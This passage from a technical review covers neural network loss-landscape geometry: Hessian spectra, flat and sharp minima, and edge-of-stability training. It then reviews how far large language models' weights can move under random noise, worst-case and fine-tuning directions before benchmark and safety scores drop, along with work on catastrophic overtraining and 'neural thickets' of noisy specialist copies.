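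Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, reproduced the pattern without a network. They drew the logit derivatives at random, but gave all derivatives of the same logit a shared component. With ten classes and 1,000 weights, their random model had nine outlier eigenvalues, or ten if the shared components differed in length. Since a random model with so little structure produces the same spectrum, we can infer little from the number of outliers about what a network has learned, beyond how many classes it distinguishes.

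### Spectra of language models

For a language model, every token in the vocabulary is a class. Meterez and colleagues trained a model with 168 million weights on 3 billion tokens of web text, using a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. They varied the batch size, the number of examples whose gradients are averaged in each training step. At batch sizes of 1 and 64, the spectrum had a head of roughly 8,000 larger eigenvalues, about 0.005% of the total. Their directions lay mostly in the final matrix, which converts activations into token scores.

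Beyond the largest eigenvalues, the rest shrank steadily without collapsing to zero. In the Gauss–Newton matrix, they fell almost in inverse proportion to their rank, so the ten-millionth was about 1/80 the size of the 100,000th. At this rate, the eigenvalues ranked from one million to ten million add up to about as much as those ranked from 100,000 to one million. The curvature along a random direction depends on the sum of all the eigenvalues, so a vast number of weakly curved directions can together influence the effect of noise even though none is sharp. These directions were spread over all types of layer, roughly in proportion to the number of weights in each.

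The optimiser also affects which directions count as sharp. Language models usually train with Adam, a version of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Meterez and colleagues therefore also measured the curvature after rescaling it the same way. At a batch size of 1,024, the rescaled Hessian had extreme positive and negative outliers, almost all of them in one set of perceptron weights. They suggest that some neurons were nearly inactive and had gradients close to zero, so the rescaling divided by a tiny number.

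Measurements on larger models are much coarser. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spectrum of a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, when published work had not gone above 7 billion. Granziol and Juarev then studied OpenAI's open-weight model with about 120 billion weights and found large negative eigenvalues on Wikipedia text. The model was therefore not at a minimum for that text, so the simple bound on the rise in loss, which assumes a minimum, doesn't apply. They took ten Lanczos steps on passages of 64 tokens and describe the result as only indicative. Their estimate contains almost no information about the flat directions.

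Granziol and Juarev also tested whether each layer's curvature can be measured separately. On a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, leaving out the interactions between layers caused an average error of 94% in the products Hv. Adding up separate estimates for each layer can therefore give a very inaccurate estimate of the effect of a change across the whole network.

### Flat minima and performance on new data

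Sagun and colleagues recount that in 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber observed that in some regions of the landscape, changing the weights has little effect on the loss. They argued that networks in these regions do better on unseen data, and designed a training method to find them. The intuition is that the loss on new data resembles the training loss but has its minimum in a slightly different place, and a shift of a given size raises the loss less where the curvature is low.

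Keskar and colleagues revived the idea in 2016 by comparing batch sizes. Networks trained with large batches fitted the training data about as well as those trained with small ones, but did slightly worse on new data and ended in sharper regions. Sagun and colleagues found the same difference in curvature on 1,000 MNIST digits, where a batch size of 512 led to larger outlier eigenvalues than a batch size of 10 with the same learning rate and number of steps.

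The rescaling argument used contrived networks to show that a network can be made sharper without changing its predictions. Later counterexamples to the case for flat minima came from ordinary training. MacDonald and colleagues cite work by Granziol in which weight decay, a penalty on large weights, improved performance on new data even though it led to sharper minima. Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, compares two VGG-16 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, one with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch, and the other with Adam. The sharper network was more accurate on held-out images.

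MacDonald and colleagues argue that flatness helps only when the network's output also has low sensitivity to small changes in the input. They measured this sensitivity and sharpness in networks trained with several methods for improving performance on new data. In every case, input sensitivity correlated better than sharpness with the gap between training and test performance.

The idea remains influential in 2026, partly because training methods based on it work. The best known is sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for the highest loss close to the current weights and then reduces it. *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima* (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) cites many applications in which such methods improved test results. It also derives an exact formula for a direction that lowers an upper bound on the largest eigenvalue, but only for binary classifiers with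 one hidden layer. The success of these methods is compatible with the counterexamples, since a method can improve a network even if sharpness is not a reliable way to rank finished networks. In 2025 comparisons by Mason-Williams and colleagues, the better classifiers were often the sharper ones, which is evidence against ranking networks by sharpness.

### Connected low-loss regions

Two solutions may look isolated because the loss rises along the straight line between them, even though a curved path connects them at low loss. In the two-weight network from the previous section, the settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both have zero loss. Halfway along the straight line between them, the weights are (5.5, 0.55), their product is 3.025 instead of 1, and the loss is about 2.05. The curve aw = 1 also joins the two settings, and the loss is zero everywhere on it. The loss can also rise along the straight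 line between two networks that compute the same function but have their hidden units in a different order.

To avoid this problem, Sagun and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps with a batch size of 1,000, then continued from the same weights for another 25,000 steps with a batch size of 32. The loss jumped at the switch, and by the end test accuracy was about one percentage point higher. The large-batch solution looked sharper along lines extending beyond the two endpoints, as Keskar and colleagues had reported. But the loss had no barrier on the straight line between the endpoints, so Sagun and colleagues concluded that both solutions were in the same basin, by which they mean a connected region of low loss. They attribute the jump to noise from the small batches, which pushed the weights back and forth along sharp directions.

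The second solution in this experiment was derived from the first, so the experiment is weak evidence about networks trained from separate random starts. Sagun and colleagues suggest that those networks may also be connected, once symmetries are taken into account. They also cite a 2016 theoretical result by Freeman and Bruna that the solutions of ReLU networks with one hidden layer form a connected set. Networks along a low-loss path can still behave differently. The two AlexNet solutions, for example, differed in accuracy even though there was no barrier between them.

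### Does training happen in the sharp directions?

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, found that the gradient soon lies mostly within the few sharpest directions, the Hessian eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They suggested that learning may happen mostly in these directions. Fort and Ganguli's random model also reproduced this concentration of the gradient, with 71% of its squared length in 10 of 1,000 directions.

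The gradient is a misleading guide to where the remaining loss is, however, because its squared length weights each direction's share of that loss by curvature. Suppose the weights are 0.1 away from the minimum in a direction with curvature 100, and 100 away in a direction with curvature 0.001. The gradient's components are 10 and 0.1, so 99.99% of its squared length is in the sharp direction. Yet moving to the minimum would reduce the loss by 0.5 along the sharp direction and by 5 along the flat one.

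Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested the claim in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* by keeping only the part of each training step that lay in the sharp directions, and the loss stopped falling. The same happened with momentum (which carries over part of the previous step), adaptive optimisers and sharpness-aware minimisation. Song et al. call the gradient's alignment with the sharp directions spurious.

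Several experiments suggest that training progress depends mostly on the part of each step outside the sharp directions. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), small networks trained on part of CIFAR-10 learned as usual after researchers removed the sharp component from every step, although training this way from the start often diverged at high learning rates. In a run described in *BSFA* (2025), rescaling the sharp component after 4,000 steps hardly affected training speed, while rescaling the rest affected it markedly. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) extends the finding to training in which several machines learn separately and periodically average their weights.

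*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) found that training confined to the bulk made no progress. This is only an apparent exception, because the paper defines the bulk by how the final weights depend on the initial ones, not by the curvature of the loss.

Meterez and colleagues found a similar division in their language model. After applying Adam's rescaling, they estimated how much of the loss remaining at the end of training each direction accounted for. In the tail of the Gauss–Newton spectrum, this amount fell slowly with rank, roughly as 1/i^0.15 for the direction of rank i. Each tenfold range of ranks therefore held about seven times as much of the remaining loss as the range before it. Most of the learning can therefore happen through a long displacement along weakly curved directions, even though a random displacement along them has little effect.

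### How curvature changes during training

The learning rate limits how sharp a direction can be before training becomes unstable. If the weights are a distance c from the minimum in a direction with curvature λ, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies c by 1 − ηλ. The distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 150, each step overshoots the minimum and halves the distance. At 250, each step multiplies the distance by 1.5, so after ten steps it is about 58 times as long.

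According to MacDonald and colleagues, Cohen and colleagues showed in 2021 that when each step uses all the training data, the largest curvature typically rises until it reaches about this limit, 2/η. It then oscillates around that value while the loss continues to fall unevenly. The initial rise is called progressive sharpening, and the later phase is called the edge of stability. Training doesn't diverge there because a third-order effect, which the second-order expansion omits, pushes the curvature back down when it gets too high.

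MacDonald and colleagues attribute the rise in curvature to the demands of the task. If two inputs are 0.1 apart and their targets are 1 apart, a network that fits both must change its output by an average of 10 per unit of input between them. As training reduces the loss, the network becomes more sensitive to its inputs, which usually raises the curvature too. As evidence, they showed that scaling the distances between targets made sharpening more or less severe. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the curvature rises only if the level at which it settles is above its starting value and the effective learning rate leaves room for an increase. In Fort and Ganguli's model, the largest curvature rises and later falls, because the network's growing confidence eventually flattens the loss.

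Noise from small batches lowers the curvature limit. Suppose half of the examples have curvature 1, the other half have curvature 3, and the learning rate is 0.9. The full data then has curvature 2, which is below the limit of 2.2, so training on all of it converges, with each step multiplying the distance to the minimum by −0.8. Training on one random example at a time multiplies the distance by either 0.1 or −1.7, so the average squared distance grows by 45% per step.

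Meterez and colleagues checked how close their language model came to instability. They froze the local curvature at several points in training and varied the learning rate and batch size by factors of up to four. In most cases the model was within a factor of two of the point where training would diverge, and halving the learning rate always made it stable. At a batch size of 1,024, the limit depended only on the learning rate, while at smaller sizes it also depended on noise. These results exclude the 1% of text sequences with the most extreme curvature; when they were included, almost every setting diverged. Cai and colleagues, who studied models with up to 1.7 billion weights, also found that large-batch training was at the edge of stability, but they did not find this for small-batch training. Meterez and colleagues suspect that Cai's tests, which ran for at most 50 steps, were too short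 to detect instability with small batches.

The sharpness of a finished network therefore depends partly on its training settings, and two models could differ in sharpness because of those settings alone. A learning rate ten times lower allows ten times as much curvature, and Meterez and colleagues saw curvature rise again as their learning rate fell towards the end of training.

### From local curvature to long moves

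A Hessian describes the loss landscape at one point, but it doesn't show how far from that point the description holds. Meterez and colleagues tested this by replacing the real loss with a second-order approximation, continuing training on the approximation, and evaluating the resulting weights on the real loss. Starting halfway through training, the approximation predicted the fall in loss to within 10% for at most 1.9% of the training run, and at two of the three batch sizes it failed almost at once. Starting 90% of the way through, it stayed that accurate for between 8.4% and 10% of the run, where 10% was the longest stretch they tested. These late steps were also small, because the learning rate had fallen. With a constant learning rate, the approximation matched the real loss very poorly.

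Curvature can also overstate the effect of a long move. For example, a loss might have a fine ripple in one direction, 0.0001 × (1 − cos 1000s), where s is the distance moved. The curvature at s = 0 is 100, so the second-order estimate for a move of 0.1 is a rise of 0.5, but the actual rise never exceeds 0.0002. The two-gradient formula partly smooths out such ripples because it averages the curvature from −ε to ε, so a measured eigenvalue depends on the step size ε as well as on the network.

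Long moves can also raise the loss more than expected from the local curvature, for example when the loss grows as the fourth power of the distance moved. To find out what happens hundreds of units away from a model's weights, researchers have to move the weights that far and run the network.

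## Moving language models in random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen and colleagues moved the weights of three chat models far from their trained values. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an eight-billion-weight model from Mistral. Along the way, the researchers tested basic language ability with MMLU, mathematics with GSM8K, programming with HumanEval and safety with AdvBench, which measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

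For each direction δ, they plotted the score at θ + αδ as α increased. For a random direction, they drew each entry of δ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, so α is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. With d weights, this δ has length very close to √d. They searched for a worst-case direction of the same length, and they got a fine-tuning direction by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and rescaling the difference to that length. A given α therefore moves the weights equally far in every plot.

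### How far random noise can move a model

Qwen2.5-7B has about 7.6 billion weights, and the square root of that is about 87,200. Multiplying this by the noise scale gives a displacement of about 87 for a scale of 0.001 and about 870 for a scale of 0.01.

Different random directions produced nearly identical curves. For Qwen2.5-7B, the safety score stayed at its maximum of 1 up to a noise scale of 0.001. The mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the MMLU score at 0.76 up to a noise scale of 0.0015, a displacement of about 130. The programming score declined more gradually, from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at a scale of 0.003 and 0.45 at 0.005. At 0.006, a displacement of about 520, the model solved no programming problems.

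Chen and colleagues don't report the size of the weights, so we can't tell whether these moves are large relative to the model. If a typical weight were 0.02, the weight vector would have a length of about 1,740. Noise of 0.0015 per weight would move the model by 7.5% of that length, and noise of 0.01 would move it by half. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by scaling the noise in each layer to between 0.9% and 2.5% of the length of that layer's weights.

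Chen and colleagues also ran a statistical test on Qwen2.5-7B and the safety benchmark, using 100,000 samples. Under their strict criterion, a random direction passes only if the score doesn't fall at all. They calculated a 99% confidence lower bound on the share of directions that pass. With so many samples, this bound is only about a quarter of a percentage point below the observed share. They report that more than 90% of directions pass at a noise scale of 0.01, and more than 65% at 0.02.

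The noise scale in this result is less certain than the percentage. The settings listed for the strict test go up to only 0.003, and in the same model's raw results the safety score is constant only up to 0.001. The main text gives 0.003 as the scale the test established, but the appendix gives 0.03 for the same calculation. An earlier version of the paper also used 0.003, which corresponds to a displacement of about 260. That is a safer estimate of the basin's size than 870, and it is still much larger than most of the fine-tuning distances below.

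Larger models had wider basins. Among six Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion weights (0.5B), had no flat region, and the 32B model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7B model's, measured in noise per weight. Total displacement also grows with the square root of the number of weights, so the 32B model could move about four times as far as the 7B model within its basin. Three models that process both images and text also had basins.

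Basin width also varied between abilities. No basin was wider than the one for MMLU. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was equally wide and the programming basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the MMLU basin. Chen and colleagues infer that pre-training creates a wide basin for basic abilities and that later training creates narrower ones inside it. However, they also found that easier tests tend to have wider basins, so differences in difficulty, rather than the order of training, could explain some of this pattern.

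### Steady scores and changing probabilities

Peng and colleagues had earlier described a gradual decline under noise. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of measure. When they scored Qwen2.5-7B by the probability it gave to reference answers, its curve was also smooth. The flat basin appeared only when they marked the model's own answers right or wrong.

Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.6 and a rival 0.3, and noise changes these to 0.5 and 0.4. A model that always picks the most probable token still gives the right answer, but its loss on that token rises from 0.51 to 0.69. If the probabilities then shift to 0.44 and 0.46, the answer becomes wrong, but the loss rises only to 0.82. A right-or-wrong score therefore stays constant while the right token's lead shrinks, then drops suddenly when the rival overtakes it.

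Long answers make the drop steeper. If a solution takes 200 tokens and each token independently has a 99.9% chance of not spoiling it, the solution succeeds 82% of the time. At 99% per token, the success rate is 13%, and at 97% it is 0.2%.

Chen and colleagues think this threshold effect does not fully explain the basin. They gave noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B a harmful request and always took the most probable token, so that only the noise could change the response. At a stated noise scale of 0.01, all the copies refused, but in different words. The noise had changed which tokens were most probable, but not whether the model refused, which is what the benchmark measures.

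The smooth curve also provides a check on the second-order approximation. Chen and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-2, with 127 million weights, and added noise to its weights. Its loss was 3.05 without noise and 3.13 at a noise scale of 0.01, a displacement of about 113. If that rise of 0.08 grew with the square of the distance, it would reach 0.32 at a scale of 0.02 and 0.50 at 0.025, but the actual rises were 0.63 and 1.57. The local curvature therefore underestimates the rise in loss from long random moves, although it is consistent with the rises at 0.005 and 0.01.

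A model's average score can stay constant while many of its answers change. If 8% of answers go from right to wrong and another 8% from wrong to right, the score is the same but 16% of the answers have changed. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports such changes after a weight perturbation of only 0.00001 partway through pre-training. After 200 more training steps, the validation loss was still close to that of the unperturbed run, but the most probable token differed in 35.7% of cases and 16.2% of benchmark answers had changed. Because training amplified the perturbation, the result shows how training paths separate and gives little evidence of how much the same perturbation would alter a finished model. Still, neither the size of the initial perturbation nor the final loss revealed how much the model's behaviour had changed.

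### Worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Along the worst-case direction, all three models had lost every tested ability by the smallest step plotted, so the experiment gives only an upper limit on how far a model can safely move in that direction. Chen and colleagues compare the curve to a cliff, which fits the earlier picture of a few very sharp directions.

Fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. Chen and colleagues call fine-tuning benign when the data is similar to what the model had already seen. For this case they used the difference in weights between Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-1M, a version the developer had fine-tuned further. Along this direction, the safety score behaved much as it did under random noise. For ordinary data, they fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers that differs more from the original training data. The basin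 was narrower along that direction, and its edge was steeper. Along the direction produced by fine-tuning on harmful data, the model quickly lost all its abilities.

The same direction can be flat for one ability and sharp for another. Chen and colleagues computed gradient directions from two sets of programming examples, one with hidden security flaws and one without. On MMLU, the basin was about equally wide along both directions, but on the safety test it was much narrower along the direction from the flawed code.

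These plots follow a straight line, often well past the point where training stopped. The table below lists the actual distances between pairs of models, along with two random moves for comparison.

| Change | Euclidean length |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base model to chat model | 26 |
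| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-1M | 152 |
| Random noise of 0.003 per weight | about 260 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B to a version trained on DeepSeek's outputs | 359 |
| Random noise of 0.006 per weight | about 520 |
| Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,821 |

The weights of the base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B are only 26 apart, a tenth of the length of random noise at a scale of 0.003. Training over that distance turned a text predictor into a chat assistant. Chen and colleagues left base models out of their experiments because, they write, such models can't hold a conversation at all. Random noise of length 26 leaves the benchmark scores unchanged.

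Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B are both working models, although their weights are 1,821 apart. A random move less than a third as long reduces Qwen2.5-7B's programming score to zero. Training can therefore take a model outside the random basin without breaking it. Chen and colleagues conclude that all common fine-tuning runs stay within the basin, but the model trained on DeepSeek's outputs lies outside their own radius of about 251, which they calculate for seven billion weights.

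### What basin size can guarantee

Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from any move, including one in the worst direction. The limit is for a smoothed score, which is the average score of many copies of the model, each with fresh random noise of scale σ added to its weights. Write p(θ) for the smoothed score at θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. After a displacement Δ,

p(θ + Δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(θ)) − ‖Δ‖/σ)

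where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The noisy copies of the original model form a round cloud around θ, and those of the changed model form an identical cloud around θ + Δ. If the two centres are close compared with σ, the clouds mostly overlap, so their average scores can't differ much. This holds whatever the direction of Δ, because the clouds are round.

With σ = 0.003 and a smoothed score of 0.9, the smoothed score is guaranteed to be at least 0.83 after a displacement of 0.001, 0.61 after 0.003, and only 0.02 after 0.01. The copies are about 260 from the centre, but each cloud of copies is only about 0.003 wide along the line joining the two centres. The basin's length is therefore roughly √d times the distance with a useful guarantee, or 87,000 times for this model.

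Chen and colleagues put the guaranteed region at 0.01 and acknowledge that common fine-tuning runs go beyond it. The shortest move they list is about 0.07. The theorem also applies only to the average over noisy copies, both before and after fine-tuning. It gives no guarantee for the single, noise-free network that people normally use, so it is compatible with the cliff.

The guarantee improves as the smoothed score p(θ) approaches 1. If p(θ) were exactly 1, no displacement of the weights could reduce it, but that would require almost every possible setting of the weights to score perfectly, because normally distributed noise can reach any setting, however rarely.

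For practical purposes, Chen and colleagues rely instead on the conjecture that benign fine-tuning should harm existing abilities less than random noise does, because it is meant to improve the model. The distances in their own experiment with the 127-million-weight model don't support this for moves of equal length. Random noise moved the weights a distance of 113 and raised the loss on pre-training text from 3.05 to 3.13. Fine-tuning moved them only about 1.1, but raised the loss to 4.27 when the training data was mathematics and to 4.90 when it was another collection of web text. If the units in their results are right, fine-tuning raised the loss more than ten times as much as random noise did, with a move about a hundredth as long.

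The evidence better supports a weaker form of the conjecture, that a model more robust to noise also forgets less when fine-tuned. Chen and colleagues trained a model with fresh noise of scale 0.01 on its weights at every step. Noise of scale 0.035 then raised its loss by 0.41, compared with 4.36 for a model trained ordinarily. In a longer pair of runs, fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the loss on pre-training text by 0.40 for the noise-trained model and 0.55 for the ordinary one. They describe the correspondence as strict, but their results include an exception. A model trained with mild noise on its activations was more robust to random weight noise than the ordinary model, yet it forgot more when fine-tuning on mathematics, code and web text moved the weights furthest.

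### Longer pre-training and sensitivity to noise

More pre-training can make a model easier to damage. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. Every model came from a complete run in which the learning rate fell to zero, not from partway through a longer one. They then added random noise to each group of weights, in proportion to that group's spread at the start of training.

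For the 30-million-weight model, a given amount of noise raised perplexity more the longer pre-training had lasted. The increase in loss must have grown too, because a constant increase in loss would have raised perplexity less as the models improved. For example, adding 0.1 to the loss raises a perplexity of 40 by 4.2, but a perplexity of 30 by only 3.2.

As training continued, perplexity after adding noise followed a U-shape. Early on, extra training improved the model more than it increased the damage from noise, but later the damage grew faster than the model improved. The turning point came sooner with stronger noise. Without noise, a model trained for longer could therefore be better than an earlier one, but worse when both received the same noise. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining when it happens after fine-tuning or any other modification.

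They derive the same pattern for a network that multiplies two d × d matrices, W₁W₂, to imitate a target matrix. Starting from small weights, such a network learns the target's components one at a time, from strongest to weakest. Learning a component of strength s removes s² from the squared error. But it also makes both matrices larger, so noise in one matrix is multiplied by larger weights in the other. With noise of standard deviation γ, this adds 2dγ²s to the expected error. The net change is

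2dγ²s − s² = s(2dγ² − s)

which is positive for any component weaker than 2dγ². If d is 100 and γ is 0.05, that threshold is 0.5. Learning a component of strength 2 lowers the expected error by 3, whereas learning one of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.04. Longer training adds only weak components, which contribute little to accuracy but still increase the cost of noise.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect in the small models. At a fixed learning rate, the longer a model had been pre-trained, the more fine-tuning on mathematics, code or question answering raised its perplexity on the original web text. Springer and colleagues use the learning rate to keep the size of the weight change roughly constant, but they do not formally justify this. Two models' weights can change by different amounts at the same learning rate, so only the noise experiment compares changes of a fixed size. Choosing the best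 learning rate for each model removed this effect of longer pre-training on some tasks but not others. On two classification tasks, even performance on the task itself eventually got worse.

Springer and colleagues saw the effect in a larger model as well. They fine-tuned intermediate versions of OLMo-1B on Anthropic-HH, a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens then scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on several general benchmarks, although it had been better before fine-tuning. When they trained the model to answer questions about images, its score on that task kept improving with longer pre-training, but it lost more of some older abilities.

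These versions came from a single pre-training run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. The small controlled runs remove that confound, but they are much smaller in scale than OLMo-1B. In models with 7 billion weights, Springer and colleagues found no catastrophic overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens.

### Later tests and other explanations

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) attribute catastrophic overtraining to the falling learning rate during pre-training. A lower rate allows the largest curvature of the loss to rise, and a model that starts fine-tuning in a sharper region forgets more. They fine-tuned four models with about one billion weights each and compared them at equal fine-tuning loss. Fine-tuning runs with higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and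 their internal activations moved further from those of the original model.

Rofin and colleagues argue that differences in the size of the update can't easily explain this, because all the runs reached the same loss. But runs can reach the same loss at different Euclidean distances from their starting weights. Of the two Alpaca runs in the table above, the one with a learning rate 3.3 times as high ended more than 12 times as far from its starting weights. So their experiment doesn't show how much of the extra forgetting came from longer moves and how much from sharper directions.

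A falling learning rate also doesn't fully explain the controlled runs, since Springer and colleagues reduced it to zero in all of them and still found more sensitivity after longer training. Longer runs do spend more steps at low rates, which might account for some of the difference. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no definitive proof that large language models show the rising curvature seen in other networks, although several studies are consistent with it.

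*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) examines a related sensitivity, whether slightly perturbed training runs end up in different places. Longer pre-training made fine-tuning less stable in this sense for some versions of BERT, an older language model, and for OLMo on mathematics problems. It made fine-tuning more stable in small image models. Springer and colleagues conjecture that growing sensitivity is universal. The language model results give this some support, but the image results are a reason to doubt it.

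The same pre-trained model can also lose more or less of its ability depending on the path fine-tuning takes from its weights. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) again uses OLMo-1B, but replaces the abrupt switch to instruction data with a gradual change from the pre-training loss to the fine-tuning loss. This reduced the harm from overtraining, as did mixing a fixed share of pre-training text into the fine-tuning data.

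### Model size and training length

Chen and colleagues found that robustness to noise increases with model size, while Springer and colleagues found that it decreases with training length. These results are compatible because a larger model has not necessarily seen more text per weight. OLMo-1B, with a little over a billion weights, showed overtraining beyond about 2.5 trillion tokens, or roughly 2,000 tokens per weight. A 7-billion-weight model trained on 3 trillion tokens has seen only about 430 per weight. If overtraining depends on this ratio, it would begin in that model at around 14 trillion tokens, far beyond the range that Springer and colleagues tested. No experiment described here has tested this extrapolation.

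The ratio of training text to weights might also explain part of the effect of size. Chen and colleagues compared finished Qwen2.5 models without controlling for training length. If the models were all trained on similar amounts of text, the 0.5-billion-weight model had about 64 times as much text per weight as the 32-billion-weight one, and overtraining could partly explain its lack of a basin.

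The two papers also conflict directly. Chen and colleagues report that the basin of their 127-million-weight model kept widening during pre-training, and they suggest that training past the usual stopping point could make models more robust to fine-tuning. In models of comparable size, Springer and colleagues found instead that sensitivity grew with longer training. Most of their evidence comes from much longer training, since Chen and colleagues describe a standard run of about 160 tokens per weight, while the runs of Springer and colleagues' 30-million-weight model ranged from about 130 to more than 4,000. Chen and colleagues also followed one model through its training, whereas Springer and colleagues compared separate, completed runs. Neither difference fully resolves the conflict, because Springer and colleagues report that sensitivity increased throughout their range, including at the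 short end.

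## Do small random weight changes create different specialists?

Random noise of 0.001 per weight barely changes Qwen2.5-7B's average benchmark scores. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) argues that many noisy copies of such a model are nevertheless specialists, better than the original at one task and worse at others. It calls a neighbourhood full of these specialists a thicket. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the main gains but disputes this explanation.

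### Counting improved copies and comparing their strengths

Gan and Isola added noise of scale 0.001 to Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Their first measure, solution density, is the probability that a noisy copy beats the original's score s by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

With m set to 0, the density is the share of copies that match or beat the original. Among 500 copies of each model, that share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. The density for larger margins, such as five percentage points, also grew with model size.

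A share of about 60% is less surprising than it may seem. For a very short step, the change in a task's loss depends mainly on the slope, and a random step is as likely to go downhill as uphill, so about half of these steps should help with any task for which the weights aren't already at a minimum. Luck in scoring has a similar effect, because copies no better or worse than the original would match or beat its measured score about half the time. The rise from 0% may therefore mainly show that random weight changes damage small models but not large ones, as Chen and colleagues also found. The results for larger margins are better evidence of real improvement.

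The second measure, spectral discordance, describes specialisation. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, then calculated

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two different tasks)

D is 0 if the same copies are best at every task, and 1 if a copy's rank on one task is unrelated to its rank on the others. With seven tasks, D can reach 7/6, when strength on one task tends to go with weakness on others. D increased with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that larger models have more specialised neighbours.

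But D would also be 1 if all copies were equally good and their scores differed only by chance. In a small model, noise that damages a copy probably lowers its scores on every task, which makes the rankings agree. D could therefore rise with size partly because noise does less of this damage to larger models.

Gan and Isola also produced a thicket in a small perceptron that predicts the next value of a curve. When they pre-trained it on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, copies with noise added to their weights continued a straight line in many different ways, some better than the original's. Without pre-training, small noise had little effect on the predicted shape. After pre-training on lines alone, the original was already nearly perfect and noise couldn't improve it. Varied training data seems to matter, at least in this small network.

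They argue that the pre-training loss can be flat even where the losses of individual tasks are sloped. At a minimum of the average loss, the tasks' gradients average to zero, but no individual gradient has to be zero.

### Selecting copies and letting them vote

To exploit these differences, Gan and Isola made 5,000 copies of a model and added noise of scale 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003 to each copy's weights. They scored each copy on 200 training questions, kept the best 50, and answered each test question by majority vote. Llama-3.1-8B's score on Countdown rose from 10.8% to 63.6%. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, improved from 64.8% to 85.0% on Countdown and from 60.6% to 73.7% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

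With equal training computation, the method mostly matched or beat reinforcement learning. However, the main comparison gave the models trained by reinforcement learning one attempt per question, while the noisy copies had 50 votes. When the OLMo models trained by reinforcement learning also had 50 votes, they reached about 79% on Countdown.

Part of the gain comes only from better formatting, as Gan and Isola acknowledge. They broke down the results for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on GSM8K, using a strict checker that rejects a correct number in the wrong format. Fixing the format of answers the original model had already worked out added 19.0 percentage points, and correctly answering questions it had got wrong added 12.3. Formatting therefore accounted for about three-fifths of the newly accepted answers. The 12.3 points came from a vote of 50 copies, so they don't show how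 much better any single copy was.

Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, kept only the best of 1,000 noisy copies and compared its score on the 200 questions used to select it with its score on new questions. The best copy's scores are averages over five runs.

| Model size and task | Original, selection questions | Best copy, selection questions | Original, new questions | Best copy, new questions |
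|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, GSM8K | 57.1% | 61.4% | 43.8% | 44.0% |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 79.3% | 61.5% | 66.1% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 58.0% | 63.3% | 41.0% | 39.8% |
| 3B, Countdown | 12.5% | 26.2% | 15.5% | 18.9% |

The best copy gained at least four points on the selection questions in every case, but its gain on new questions was usually much smaller, and on MATH-500 its score fell. This pattern would be expected from picking the highest of many noisy scores. If 1,000 equally good models each had an independent two-in-three chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, the best would score about 11 points above the average by luck.

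Dufour and colleagues found such a gap for OLMo on Countdown, where the best copy gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 on new ones. (Copies of one model tend to fail on the same questions, so luck probably explains less than my simple calculation suggests.) The selected copies were hardly better than random ones. On 200 new questions, they averaged 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for randomly chosen copies and 67.7% for the original.

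### Similar gains without changing the weights

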